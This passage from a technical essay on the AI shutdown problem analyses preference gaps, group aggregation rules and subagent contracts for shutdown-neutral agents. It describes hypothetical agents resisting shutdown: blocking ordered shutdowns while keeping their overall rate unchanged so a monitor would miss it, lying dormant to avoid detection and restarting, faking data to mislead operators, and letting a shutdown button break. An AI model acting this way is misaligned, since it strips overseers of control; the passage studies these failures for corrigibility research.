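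| Agent | Cost of resisting, in paperclips |
|---|---|
| Utility set with k from −2 to 2 | 1.6 or more |
| Utility set with k from −10 to 10 | 8 or more |
| Utility set with every value of k | No cost is high enough |
| Neutral agent | Anything above zero |

If resisting shutdown loses the agent less than this amount, an agent with a utility set has a preference gap between allowing shutdown and resisting it. On Thornley's definition of a preference, it will then sometimes resist. An agent that keeps to the status quo when it has a gap would do better, if the status quo is to allow shutdown. Wider gaps make an agent with a utility set less reliable, so Thornley's proposal, which has unlimited gaps, also needs Neutrality to keep the agent safe.

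### The Pareto rule in a group of neutral agents

The mismatch also means that the k = −1 example shows only that the Pareto rule allows a planner to close a gap shared by agents with utility sets. If the ten agents are neutral, the same planner violates the rule.

Suppose resisting shutdown loses half a paperclip at both lengths. The planner's function gives −0.9 for allowing shutdown and −0.1 − 0.5 = −0.6 for resisting, so the group resists even though all ten neutral agents prefer to allow it. This conflict doesn't arise for agents with utility sets, because they have a preference gap between the two options and the Pareto rule therefore permits the group to resist.

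No other choice of k would satisfy the strict Pareto rule for neutral agents. To satisfy it, the group would have to follow its members' preferences however small the loss from resisting, and the argument about single agents would then apply to the group. So an expected-utility group whose members are all neutral and all prefer L+ to L must break the rule somewhere.

A group can obey the rule if, like its members, it gives up Independence. It can add up the scores that its members give each lottery under Neutrality+ and choose the lottery with the highest sum. The group then satisfies Neutrality+, and it prefers one lottery to another with the same possible lengths whenever every member does.

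The Pareto rule allows even this group to prefer L to S when each is certain, because its members have no preference between the two. By the small-improvement test, a group with that preference has lost the gap. But it will still not give anything up to make late shutdown more likely when both lengths are possible, and Thornley argues that a competent agent only ever faces choices where both are possible.

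This protection requires all ten agents to agree. If one is an ordinary maximiser that prefers to resist, the Pareto rule allows the group to resist.

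## Rules that require a group to keep a shared gap

The Pareto rule doesn't apply when every member has a gap, so the planner who picked k = −1 could close a gap that ten agents shared. Kurata and Nakamura propose a companion rule for such cases.

### The dual Pareto rule

Suppose some people prefer policy A to policy B and the rest can't compare the two. The Pareto rule doesn't apply, because not everyone finds A at least as good as B. But none of them finds B at least as good as A, so the dual Pareto rule, which Kurata and Nakamura write as Pareto*, does apply. Under this rule, if no member finds one lottery at least as good as another, neither does the group.

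When the preferences of the group and all its members are complete, the rule only requires the group to share any preference that every member has. This is because a member who doesn't find B at least as good as A must then prefer A.

Gaps make the rule more demanding. None of the ten agents on the server finds either S or L at least as good as the other, so the rule requires the group to have a gap between them too. A planner who picks k = −1 breaks the rule, because the group then finds L at least as good as S although no agent does.

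The same two steps work for any pair of lotteries, so the dual rule implies a weaker one that Kurata and Nakamura call Pareto Incomparability: if every member has a gap between two lotteries, so does the group. If nine agents have a gap between S and L and the tenth prefers L, for example, the dual rule stops the group from preferring S, but Pareto Incomparability places no limit on how the group ranks the two. It also does not protect members' preferences. A group could reverse every preference that the ten agents share, so that it preferred L to L+, and still have exactly the same gaps as they do.

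The dual rule is the same as groundedness, which Endriss and Grandi assumed in their theorem about oligarchies. Kurata and Nakamura work out what this condition means for groups that rank lotteries.

### Every combination of functions

Their main theorem is about members and groups with utility sets. It assumes that there are two outcomes which every function of every member ranks the same way, as every function on the server ranks L+ above L. Now take one function from each member's set, in any combination. The dual rule holds exactly when, for every such combination, the group's set contains a function of the form

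u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where no weight is negative and at least one is positive.

One half of the proof is short. Suppose no member finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q. Each member then has a function that gives q the higher expected utility. One of the group's functions is a weighted sum of these, so it also gives q the higher expected utility, and the group doesn't find p at least as good as q.

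For the other half, suppose the group's set contains no weighted sum of some combination. By a standard result about separating convex sets, there are then two lotteries, p and q, such that every function in the combination gives q the higher expected utility and no function in the group's set does. So no member finds p at least as good as q, but the group does, which breaks the dual rule. The assumption about L and L+ stops the functions in a combination from cancelling out. Without it, two members might have opposite functions, which can add up to a constant.

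The formula is the same as in the 2015 theorem about the ordinary Pareto rule, but here every combination must produce some function in the group's set. The 2015 theorem instead required every function in that set to come from some combination. Kurata and Nakamura also describe a minimal rule, Non-Reversal: if every member prefers p to q, the group must not find q at least as good as p.

| Rule | What the group's utility set must satisfy | Can the planner keep only k = −1? |
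|---|---|---|
| Non-Reversal | At least one function comes from some combination | Yes |
| Pareto rule | Every function comes from some combination | Yes |
| Dual Pareto rule | Every combination produces some function | No |

The planner fails because of combinations in which all ten agents use the same function. If each uses k = 2, every weighted sum ranks lotteries by k = 2, so the group's set must include that function. The same is true for k = −2 and every value in between.

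### When all members have the same preferences

If the group also obeys the ordinary Pareto rule, it can't add any functions from outside the range. Kurata and Nakamura conclude that when all members have the same utility set and both rules hold, the group has that set too, apart from differences of scale that don't affect any ranking. The group of ten agents therefore has the same gap as each of its members.

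This conclusion can also be proved without utility sets. Suppose all the members have the same preferences, of whatever kind. By the Pareto rule, the group finds p at least as good as q whenever the members do. By the dual rule, it does so only if at least one member does, and so all of them do. This makes the group's preferences the same as the members'. The result therefore also covers neutral agents, which no utility set can represent, and agents with unlimited gaps, which the theorem excludes by assuming bounded utility sets. Adding the dual rule prevents a group of neutral agents from preferring L to S when each is certain, which the Pareto rule alone would allow.

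Neutral agents that want different things can also form a neutral group that obeys both rules if every member has gaps between lotteries whose possible lengths differ. The group has those gaps too, and it ranks lotteries with the same possible lengths by adding up its members' Neutrality+ scores. It ranks far more options this way than it would under the unanimity rule, because adding scores settles disagreements about lotteries with the same possible lengths.

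When members have different utility sets, the group may keep only part of a gap they share. Suppose one agent on the server has k from −2 to 0.5 and another has k from −0.5 to 2. Both have a gap between S and L. The dual rule requires the group's range to include the overlap, from −0.5 to 0.5, and the Pareto rule keeps the group's range between −2 and 2. A planner who keeps only the overlap preserves the gap between S and L, but the group will prefer any late plan that makes over half a paperclip more than L. If both agents' gaps were unlimited, the overlap would also be unlimited.

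### One member with complete preferences

Both rules have a serious weakness. If nine agents have the full range from −2 to 2 and the tenth is an ordinary maximiser with k = −1, the group adopts the tenth agent's ranking.

This satisfies the Pareto rule, because if all ten agents find p at least as good as q, then the tenth does, and so does the group. It also satisfies the dual rule, because if none of them finds p at least as good as q, then the tenth doesn't, and neither does the group. In terms of the theorem, every combination contains the tenth agent's only function, and the group can give that function all the weight. The result would be the same with nine thousand other agents instead of nine. The group now prefers late shutdown and will give up paperclips to make it more likely.

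The two rules require only that the group's range of k include −1 and stay between −2 and 2. The full range passes, but so does −1 by itself, so the rules don't require the group to keep a shared gap. With a second maximiser at k = 1, the planner could choose any single value from −1 to 1 and so decide which way the group leans.

McCarthy and colleagues add a condition for cases where only one member has a gap. In a group of two, this condition stops the group from simply copying the member with complete preferences. But if another agent with the same gap joins, the condition no longer applies, and the group can copy the member with complete preferences.

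The dual rule protects a gap that every member has. A single agent without the gap removes that protection, even if nobody intended to give that agent a special say, so designers who rely on the rule have to control who joins.

### Gaps that come from uncertain beliefs

So far, the members have known the probabilities, and their gaps have come from their utilities. An agent can also have gaps because it is unsure of the probabilities. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, an agent has one utility function and a range of probabilities it considers plausible. It finds one option at least as good as another only if the first option's expected utility is at least as high at every probability in the range.

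Such an agent can rank any two certain outcomes, so it isn't a POST agent. But a POST agent might also be unsure how likely someone is to press the shutdown button, or whether a plan will work. A group that adopted the dual rule to protect its members' gaps between early and late shutdown would also have to keep the gaps that come from these doubts.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows that requiring a group to keep a shared gap can leave it much worse off. In the paper's example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which gives each of them a utility of 0. The reform's effect depends on which of two states of the world occurs. Both politicians think the probability of one state, A, is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

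| Utility of the reform | State A | State B | Expected, if A has probability 0.2 | Expected, if A has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | −70 | −50 | 10 |
| Bob | −70 | 30 | 10 | −50 |
| Ann and Bob together | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |

Each politician has a gap between the reform and the status quo. Neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform, because the reform is better for Ann if A has a probability of 0.8 and better for Bob if A has a probability of 0.2. Under the dual rule, the group must not find the status quo at least as good either. But if the group gives Ann and Bob equal weight, the reform loses 40 in total in both states, so the group prefers the status quo whatever probabilities it uses, which breaks the rule.

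Unequal weights don't help, because a different reform causes the same problem. If Ann counts four times as much as Bob, the problem arises with a reform whose stakes are four times as high for Bob, with utilities of −280 and 120. Both still have a gap, and the weighted total is again negative in both states. Narrowing the range of probabilities doesn't help either. If the politicians put the probability of A between 0.49 and 0.51, utilities of 100 and −102 are enough to cause the problem. Ann gains about 1 on average at a probability of 0.51, Bob gains about 1 at 0.49, and together they lose 2 in either state.

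The theorem behind the example assumes that for each member there is a pair of outcomes between which only that member has a preference. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' functions, and the dual rule leaves two possibilities. Either all members with positive weight share one precise probability estimate, or only one member has any weight, which makes that member a dictator over the group's utilities. Ann and Bob's group must adopt one member's utilities and ignore the other's, even though the two have exactly the same beliefs.

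This impossibility depends on the group having only one utility function. A group whose members have utility sets avoids it because the group can keep a different weighted sum for each combination. Ann and Bob could avoid it with the unanimity rule, which gives their group a gap between the reform and the status quo and satisfies both Pareto rules. But whenever they disagreed, the group would be unable to rank even outcomes that involve no uncertainty. The ten agents on the server wouldn't face the problem if they shared one precise forecast.

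### Agreement for opposite reasons

Ann and Bob agree that the status quo isn't at least as good as the reform, Ann because she thinks state A is likely and Bob because he thinks it is unlikely. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity, where people share a preference between two options but have different reasons for it. He argues that such agreement gives society no reason to follow it, even if everyone involved is fully rational.

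*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of voters who disagree about whether an amendment should pass, but who all believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. If someone proposes deciding the matter by a two-thirds rule, both camps support the proposal because each expects to get the result it wants, though they can't both be right.

Examples of spurious unanimity usually involve people with different beliefs, but Kurata and Nakamura show that under the dual rule it can arise even when everyone has the same range of beliefs. A member can deny that the status quo is at least as good as the alternative if it is worse at even one plausible probability, and different members can use different probabilities.

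The ordinary Pareto rule is less exposed to this, because it applies only when each member's judgement holds at every probability that the member considers plausible. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) show in *Robust Social Decisions* that, under this rule, the group may use only probabilities that all the members with positive weight consider plausible. In their example, the French and British governments assess a European climate policy. The French think there is a 10 to 50 per cent probability that global warming will reach 4°C under the policy, and the British think 40 to 60 per cent. To respect both, the European Commission has to use probabilities between 40 and 50 per cent.

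If the French range were 10 to 30 per cent, the two ranges would not overlap, and the Commission would have to give one government no weight. So the ordinary rule requires some overlap in beliefs, while the dual rule requires beliefs that are identical and precise.

### Applying the rule only where tastes agree

Both papers respond by restricting their rule to choices where members have the same tastes, meaning that they all rank the possible outcomes, and lotteries over them, the same way. Any remaining disagreement is then about probabilities.

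To illustrate this, Kurata and Nakamura change their example so that the reform gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B. Ann now puts the probability of A between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob between 0.2 and 0.3. The reform's expected utility is −10 to 10 for Ann and −50 to −40 for Bob. Neither politician finds the reform at least as good as the status quo.

Under the restricted Pareto rule, the group may use any probabilities that are weighted averages of its members' plausible ones. A planner could therefore choose 0.8 alone, which gives the reform an expected utility of 10, and the group would adopt the reform. This is much like choosing k = −1 from the server agents' utility sets. The restricted dual rule forbids choosing 0.8 alone, because if each member picks any one of their plausible probabilities, the group's range must include some weighted average of those picks. If Ann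 picks 0.6 and Bob picks 0.3, the range must include a probability between those two, and at any such probability the reform is worse than the status quo.

The table applies all four rules to the climate example. It shows which probabilities of 4°C warming the Commission may use.

| Rule | French 10–50%, British 40–60% | French 10–30%, British 40–60% |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto rule | Only values from 40 to 50% | One government has no weight |
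| Dual Pareto rule | One government has no weight | One government has no weight |
| Pareto rule where tastes agree | Only values from 10 to 60% | Only values from 10 to 60% |
| Dual rule where tastes agree | Everything from 40 to 50%, and possibly more | At least one value from 30 to 40% |

A group can always satisfy both restricted rules at once. If all its members have the same range of beliefs, the group must have exactly that range, just as it must have their utility set if they all share one.

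The restriction may exclude sensible agreements between members whose tastes differ only slightly, so Kurata and Nakamura also consider a broader version in which members test their judgements against one another's beliefs as well. It applies when each member can pick one plausible probability such that everyone would favour the same option at every probability picked. Ann and Bob fail this test in the original example, because Ann favours the reform only if the probability of A is above 0.7 and Bob only if it is below 0.3. The broader version has the same consequences for the group's beliefs as the restricted one.

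A group that must rank everything can't always obey even the restricted dual rule. If every member has a gap between two options and their tastes agree, the rule forbids the group from finding either option at least as good as the other. A single probability can satisfy the rule only when the members' beliefs barely overlap. In the climate example, the Commission could settle on 35 per cent if the French range were 10 to 30 per cent, but no single figure would work for the original ranges.

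Kurata and Nakamura discuss a two-stage alternative. The group first forms an incomplete ranking that obeys the rule, then completes it with another principle, such as judging each option by its lowest expected utility. The completed ranking no longer obeys the rule. For the ten agents on the server, S would score −2 under this principle and L would score 0. The group would then prefer late shutdown, so any gap that matters for safety has to survive the second stage too.

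### Beliefs that are plausible to different degrees

The models above treat each probability as either plausible or not. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies members who find some probabilities more plausible than others. Such a member finds option f at least as good as option g when

Σ p(s)u(f(s)) + c(p) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)) for every probability distribution p,

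where s runs over the possible states of the world. The allowance c(p) is zero for the distributions that the member considers most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. A larger allowance makes it harder for that distribution to overturn a judgement.

Nakamura proves that when plausibility comes in degrees, even the ordinary Pareto rule forces the group to ignore someone unless all members consider the same distribution most plausible. Suppose the French and British governments both took every value from 10 to 60 per cent seriously, but the French considered 45 per cent the most plausible and the British 46. One government would get no weight, whereas both would count if each value were simply plausible or not, because their ranges are identical.

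Restricting the Pareto rule to cases where tastes agree works less well here. The size of the allowances depends on the scale used to measure a member's utility, so the planner must first fix two reference outcomes. The group's beliefs then depend on which two the planner picked. Nakamura leaves open whether another reasonable weakening of the Pareto rule would do better.

These preferences may also violate transitivity and Independence. Neutral agents violate Independence too, but for a different reason, so the theorem doesn't show that they face the same problem.

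### Would the restricted rule protect POST agents?

Designers might prefer the restricted dual rule because it avoids dictators. Kurata and Nakamura prove their results only for members who can rank all certain outcomes, but the wording of the rule also covers POST agents. All ten agents on the server have a gap between S and L, and between any two lotteries that mix S and L in different proportions. Their tastes therefore agree about these options, so the rule requires the group to keep the gap.

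The protection is weaker when the agents have different goals. Suppose five of them want more paperclips and five want fewer, and the group has to compare S with a coin flip between L and L+. All ten may have a gap between S and the flip, but they disagree about whether L or L+ is better. The restricted rule therefore doesn't apply, and the group may form a preference between early and late shutdown. Designers could close this loophole with a rule that explicitly requires the group to keep any gap between plans of different lengths that all its members have, even when they disagree about plans of the same length.

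## Contracts that close gaps between group members

Under the unanimity rule, a group has a preference gap wherever its members disagree. Members can close these gaps by signing contracts. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell develop Nate Soares's idea that members who each hold a veto can often all do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. A group with such a contract acts as if its preferences were complete.

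### The pizza contract

In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any swap. They have these utilities:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Anchovy is David's favourite and John's least favourite, so the pair has a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

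Suppose they will get one pizza and one offer to swap it. With probability 1/4 they start with mushroom, and the waiter offers anchovy instead. With probability 3/4 they start with anchovy, and the waiter offers pepperoni. John vetoes the swap to anchovy and David vetoes the swap to pepperoni, so they always eat the pizza they start with. Before they know which pizza is coming, John's expected utility is 1.25 and David's is 2.5.

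If they agreed to drop both vetoes, they would eat anchovy a quarter of the time and pepperoni otherwise. This would double John's expected utility to 2.5, but David's would fall to 2.25, so he wouldn't sign. They do better if John always drops his veto and David drops his a third of the time.

| Agreement | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Both drop their vetoes | 2.5 | 2.25 |
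| John always drops his, David one time in three | 1.5 | 2.75 |

The fraction of one in three keeps the chance of anchovy unchanged. John's concession turns mushroom into anchovy in a quarter of all cases. David's turns anchovy into pepperoni in a third of three-quarters of cases, which is also a quarter. They still eat anchovy three times in four, but the rest of the time they now eat pepperoni instead of mushroom. Each values that improvement at 1, so each gains 0.25 on average.

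A single utility function can now describe what the pair does. Half of John's utility plus all of David's gives 2 for mushroom and 3.5 each for pepperoni and anchovy. A pair that maximised this sum would always give up mushroom for anchovy and would be willing to swap anchovy for pepperoni some of the time. The function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but here the members reached it by bargaining.

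### When such a contract exists

The calculation doesn't depend on the particular utilities. Take any three options A1, A2 and B, where every member prefers A2 to A1. The group starts with A1 with probability p and can swap it for B, or starts with B with probability q and can swap it for A2. It accepts the swap to B with probability a and the swap to A2 with probability b, chosen so that

p × a = q × b.

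The chance of B then stays the same, and a probability of p × a moves from A1 to A2. Everyone gains, however much they like or dislike B. Wentworth uses this version in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*.

Wentworth and Lorell call a group's preferences strongly incomplete when the group prefers one option to another and has a preference gap between each of them and a third. They claim that such a group has a reason to close its gaps by contract. If it never settles for a plan when another would suit all its members better, it will end up acting like an expected-utility maximiser.

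John and David have something to trade only because there is a third option. If they only ever chose between mushroom and anchovy, any contract that made anchovy more likely would be bad for John, and any contract that made it less likely would be bad for David.

By the small-improvement test, any gap meets the condition if the group might actually get the improved option. POST meets it in every case, because a POST agent prefers L+ to L and has a gap between S and each of them, and the same is true of any early plan and any two late plans that the agent ranks.

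The argument applies directly to shutdown. The two agents with complete preferences from the earlier example both give L a utility of 0 and L+ a utility of 1, but one gives S a utility of −2 and the other gives it 2. They share a server and change the current plan only if both agree. With probability 1/4, they are heading for L and could arrange an early shutdown instead. With probability 3/4, someone has ordered an early shutdown, and the agents could block it and carry out L+.

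With their vetoes in place, the agents do not change the shutdown time. Under the pizza contract, they always shut themselves down when they are heading for L, and they block one in three of the shutdowns that people order. Each agent gains 0.25 on average.

Early shutdown is still 75 per cent likely. One reader of Wentworth's post asked why anyone should mind if the button is just as likely to be pressed. The reply was that people want to choose when to press it. The contract shuts the server down when people wanted it to run and keeps it running when they wanted it to stop, and a monitor that only counted shutdowns would not detect this.

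### What the members need

The contract has to be enforceable, because once the pizza arrives, one of them may want to break it. John loses by keeping his word if the pizza is mushroom, and David loses if it is anchovy and he has to drop his veto. They also need a way of drawing lots that both can check, because otherwise David could keep his veto every time and claim he had won the draw.

They also need compatible beliefs about which offers are coming. Suppose David thinks a mushroom start has a probability of 1/4. Some contract will suit them both as long as John's estimate is below 4/7. Above that, John expects to make so many of the concessions that no rate David would accept is high enough. If John's estimate is lower than David's, they have more contracts to choose from, because each expects the other to make most of the concessions. They would then agree for opposite reasons, like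 the voters who all supported a two-thirds rule.

Even if John and David share the same beliefs, they have to agree on one contract. If John always drops his veto, both gain as long as David drops his more than 1/6 but less than 2/3 of the time. David gets nearly all the benefit at the low end of that range, and John does at the high end. Under Nash bargaining, a standard solution that maximises the product of the two gains, David drops his veto 5/12 of the time, so John gains about 0.38 and David about 0.19. Real bargainers may hold out for more and fail to reach a contract, in which case neither gains.

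Even a successful bargain may be unsafe. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* reports a failed attempt to make an agent accept correction by having two parts of it bargain in this way.

Finally, the argument assumes that the members use their vetoes myopically, judging each offer without considering what might come next. Suppose John and David start with mushroom, and the waiter will offer pepperoni only if they first accept anchovy. If John is myopic, he vetoes the anchovy, and they miss the pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom.

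Looking ahead isn't enough to help John, though. If he accepts the anchovy in the hope of getting pepperoni, David can veto the second swap and leave him with the pizza he likes least, so John needs David to promise not to veto it. A single agent with the same gaps can plan both swaps itself and needs no promise. Much of the dispute over the contract argument is about this difference.

### One agent pictured as a committee

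Wentworth and Lorell extend their argument from groups to single agents by treating an agent with preference gaps as a committee of its utility functions. They reason that if the members of a real committee would sign a contract, the single agent would commit in advance to act as that contract requires, or change its own preferences so that it does.

This step is less secure than the pizza example. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) replies to the contract argument, and in the discussion below it Wentworth says he has never worked through the mathematics. Petersen objects that building one agent out of several that bargain is different from building one agent whose preferences happen to have gaps. He thinks collusion would be the main obstacle to creating gaps by the first method, but he doesn't accept that the same is true of the second.

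Wentworth and Petersen also differ over who sits on the committee. For a POST agent, Wentworth imagines two members. One always prefers early shutdown, cares about the differences between early plans and is indifferent between late ones. The other always prefers late shutdown and is indifferent between early plans. Petersen would include a member for every complete ranking that agrees with the agent's existing preferences. If the only plans are S, L and L+, that makes five members, because S can rank above both late plans, equal to L+, between L+ and L, equal to L, or below both.

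Both committees reproduce the agent's ranking of the three plans, so Wentworth considers the longer list unnecessary. But no committee of this kind, whatever its size, can choose between lotteries as Thornley's neutral agent would, because no utility set fits Neutrality.

The version of the argument with fixed proportions also applies to a single agent. Suppose a neutral agent faces the same prospects as the two agents on the server. If it accepts both swaps at the contract's rates, it will still get S three times in four, and it will get L+ instead of L the rest of the time. Its result is then the same as before given early shutdown and better given late shutdown. If swapping uses no resources, Neutrality itself requires the agent to prefer this plan to leaving the shutdown time alone.

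### Choosing by plan

Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy worse than another available to it, although AI safety researchers often write that one does. The contract argument tries to establish something close to such a theorem for agents with gaps. Thornley replies that these agents can avoid the bad strategies by making a plan and sticking to it.

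Suppose an agent has L+, and someone offers to swap it for S and then to swap S for L. An agent that chooses at random each time may end up with L. An agent that plans ahead will see that it can finish with L+, S or L, and will rule out any plan that finishes with L. It can still pick either L+ or S without forming a preference between them.

Philosophers call this resolute choice, and they disagree about whether it is rational or even possible for people. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) points out that a resolute person's decision depends on branches of the decision tree that are no longer open, and asks whether that is psychologically feasible. It suggests treating the person at each moment as a separate self and having these selves cooperate to avoid any strategy if another would do better no matter what happened. Thornley only needs it to be possible to train AI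 agents to make plans and keep to them.

He concedes that this changes the agent's behaviour. In the example, the agent will refuse to swap S for L if it has already given up L+, even though it has a preference gap between S and L. An observer could describe it as indifferent between S and L+ and as preferring both to L. In his 2024 account of the proposal, Thornley says that agents that face a wide enough variety of choices will eventually behave like agents with complete preferences, a drift called "trammelling" in the discussion. He lists this among the issues still to settle.

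He also mentions a worry unrelated to money pumps. Most agents have a reason to protect their existing preferences, because a future self with different ones would pursue the wrong things. It is less clear that they have any reason to protect a preference gap, because a future self with an extra preference would still want everything the agent wants now.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen formalizes planning with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent considers all the plans still open to it and rules out any that it likes less than another. It also rules out any plan if it is indifferent between that plan and one it has ruled out. It then picks any remaining plan that wasn't worse than another remaining plan when it considered them earlier.

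This last condition works only as a tie-breaker, so the rule never requires an agent to choose against its current preferences. Under the strictest kind of resolute choice, by contrast, an agent carries out its original plan even when it would now prefer something else.

The rule requires only that the agent's preferences contain no loop in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. The preferences don't have to be transitive. Petersen proves that if an agent has no such loops and knows what each choice leads to, its preferences can never force it into a loss, even if it looks only one step ahead. It might still end up with a loss, as the random swapper does, because its preferences permit each step. An agent that looks ahead and follows the full rule avoids those losses too.

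Chance events make this harder. An agent that picks its best plan anew at each step is safe as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. That condition fails if, for example, someone predicts the agent's later choices and acts on the prediction. Petersen shows that an agent can stay safe in these cases too if it reasons backwards from its last choice and uses the rule to break ties.

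This answers the claim that only expected-utility maximisers avoid strategies that are bad by their own preferences. Petersen attributes Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion to their assumption that the agent looks one step ahead and departs from a default only for something it prefers. He leaves open how the rule would work with Thornley's other requirements. The results for chance events assume an agent represented by a set of utility functions, each paired with a probability function, so they may not hold for neutral agents.

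Petersen then asks how far the rule makes an agent drift towards complete preferences:

| What the agent has foreseen | Drift |
|---|---|
| Every choice, including those that depend on chance | None |
| Not every choice, but no new outcomes appear | None |
| Not every choice, and new outcomes appear | Some, up to a limit |

The conclusion about foreseen choices rests more on an argument about what "prefer" means than on a theorem. Petersen imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can tell that it will end up there, but this doesn't mean that it prefers the hay. It picked a plan arbitrarily and is now carrying it out.

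Unforeseen choices can produce real drift. Suppose an agent picks S over L+ and then unexpectedly gets a chance to swap S for L. Petersen's rule makes it refuse, because it already turned down something better than L. That result is reassuring, since the agent still shuts down early. But if the agent had picked L over an early-shutdown plan slightly better than S, and S then came up unexpectedly, the rule would make it refuse S and keep running.

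The limit on this drift depends on how many classes the agent's options fall into. The agent can compare any two options in the same class, but no two options in different classes. For a POST agent with complete preferences among lives of the same length, each length is a class. Petersen proves that the agent can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes, however many surprises it meets. With ten possible lengths, the best plan of each length remains one the agent might choose. The theorem assumes that no chance events occur. Petersen expects that they would make little difference, but doesn't show this.

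Under these results, the gaps that POST needs most survive, which are those between the best short plans and the best long plans. The gaps that close are between the best plan of one length and worse plans of another. An agent might therefore learn to shut down only if it could do so in the best way available.

### Permissible plans and actual behaviour

Wentworth replies that the agent's behaviour matters more than its state of mind. Suppose some permissible plans end in shutdown and others don't. The agent picks a plan when it starts up and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. If it picked a plan with no shutdown, it will stop its operators from changing the outcome. He thinks Petersen has moved all of the drift to startup rather than prevented it.

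Petersen replies that one can't describe the agent as having complete preferences even then. From S, L and L+ it will take either S or L+, so anyone who wants to give it complete preferences has to call it indifferent between those two. But if one adds an improved early plan, S+, an agent with those preferences would always choose S+ over L+, whereas this agent will still sometimes take L+. He also says that permissible plans were meant only as a test of where the agent's gaps are. Safe behaviour has to come from the rest of Thornley's proposal, above all from Neutrality.

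That defence seems right, but it concedes a lot, because it means an agent can pass Petersen's test and still interfere with the button.

A commenter on his post gives an example in which an agent has L, can swap it for S, and will then be able to swap S for L+. The rule excludes L because L+ is available. The agent may finish with S or L+, but it must first swap L for S in either case, so it reliably makes a swap across a gap. The commenter imagines an agent that lies dormant for a while to avoid detection and then restarts itself in better circumstances.

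In Thornley's framework, shutdown ends the trajectory, so an agent that wakes up again was never shut down. The example is therefore not strictly a choice between a short life and a long one. This conclusion depends on how shutdown is defined, and the definition would not reassure operators who believe they have switched an agent off.

Wentworth asked Petersen to work through a harder case, where chances to swap arise at random and the agent can commit to a plan beforehand. In the server example, suppose that with probability 1/4 the agent is heading for L and can swap to S, and with probability 3/4 it is heading for S and can swap to L+. If swapping is free and the agent can randomize its choices, it prefers swapping at the contract's rates to refusing every swap. Petersen's rule then eliminates refusing every swap, which is the plan that leaves the shutdown time alone. Several plans remain,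 including one that always blocks shutdown and one that always causes it.

So the agent has kept its gap between S and L+ and has avoided every plan that is worse by its own preferences, and this is why it interferes with shutdown. Wentworth's complaint is correct in this case.

### Would the agent resist?

Thornley replies to Wentworth that interfering usually takes resources, so a neutral agent already prefers to allow shutdown. Drift can create preferences only where the agent had none, so it doesn't reverse this one.

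Economists make a similar assumption when they study how to complete a ranking. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) starts from a group that decides by unanimity and can't rank everything. It then looks for a complete ranking that satisfies Consistency, which means that if the group finds one option at least as good as another, the complete ranking must rank it at least as high.

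Drift might still lead the agent to resist shutdown indirectly. Suppose allowing shutdown may lead to a short life with one paperclip, and resisting may lead to a long life with two. If the agent came to prefer that long life to that short one, it might start to resist. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Thornley replies that drift could create this preference only if the agent first had to choose between those two lives with no other result possible. It would later have to face the real choice, in which both actions could lead to either length. So it would have to rule out some lengths and then change its mind, which a competent agent wouldn't do. Thornley adds that this is new thinking and that he isn't yet confident of it.

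He also suggests that a neutral agent has a reason not to close its gaps at all. Doing so would use up resources, and a new preference between lives of different lengths wouldn't help the agent do better within a life of any given length.

This holds for an agent that already knows which case it is in, but not for one that chooses a plan before it knows. Under the contract's rates, the agent does better given late shutdown, because L+ has replaced L among its long lives. Suppose each swap uses up c paperclips. The long lives then improve by 1 − c. A third of the short lives result from the agent's swaps, so the short lives get worse by c/3 on average. The table shows when different agents prefer this plan to leaving the shutdown time alone, with each paperclip worth one unit of utility.

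| Agent | Prefers to interfere if each swap uses |
|---|---|
| Utility set with k from −2 to 2 | Less than 0.5 paperclips |
| Neutral agent that follows Neutrality+, with equal weights | Less than 0.75 paperclips |
| Agent that satisfies Neutrality and nothing more | Nothing at all |

Thornley's reply therefore works for Neutrality by itself, which no longer requires the plan once a swap uses any resources. One of Wentworth's readers noticed that Neutrality doesn't forbid the plan either. The reader also doubted that training could produce an agent that turns down a huge gain in one kind of case because of a tiny loss in the other. The reader argued that a person would surely accept an extra billion dollars with one outcome and a dollar less with the other. An agent that follows Neutrality+ would also accept this offer.

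The same reader listed ways interference might use no resources. A computer often has spare capacity. Making up data to mislead operators can take less work than collecting real data. If a shutdown button needs maintenance, an agent can save effort by letting it break. An agent working on a plan for the distant future can also take some computing power from that work without losing anything if it is shut down tomorrow.

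An agent that follows Neutrality+ may want to interfere before it knows its situation but not afterwards, like the agent that wanted a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf. But an agent that always sticks to its plans doesn't need to pay for a robot. Training agents to be fully resolute, so that random swaps won't hurt them, may also train them to carry out resistance they planned earlier.

Petersen's rule is safer here because it only breaks ties. When shutdown is near and resisting would lose a paperclip at either length, a neutral agent prefers to allow shutdown, and the rule doesn't override that preference. The agent would therefore drop its earlier plan. But an agent that makes plans and then drops them can waste the resources it used to prepare, and nobody has yet shown how badly neutral agents would do under the rule.

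### Members who all have the same gap

The original argument is about groups whose gaps come from disagreement. It doesn't cover a group like the ten POST agents on the server, who all have the same gap between early and late shutdown and the same preferences about everything else.

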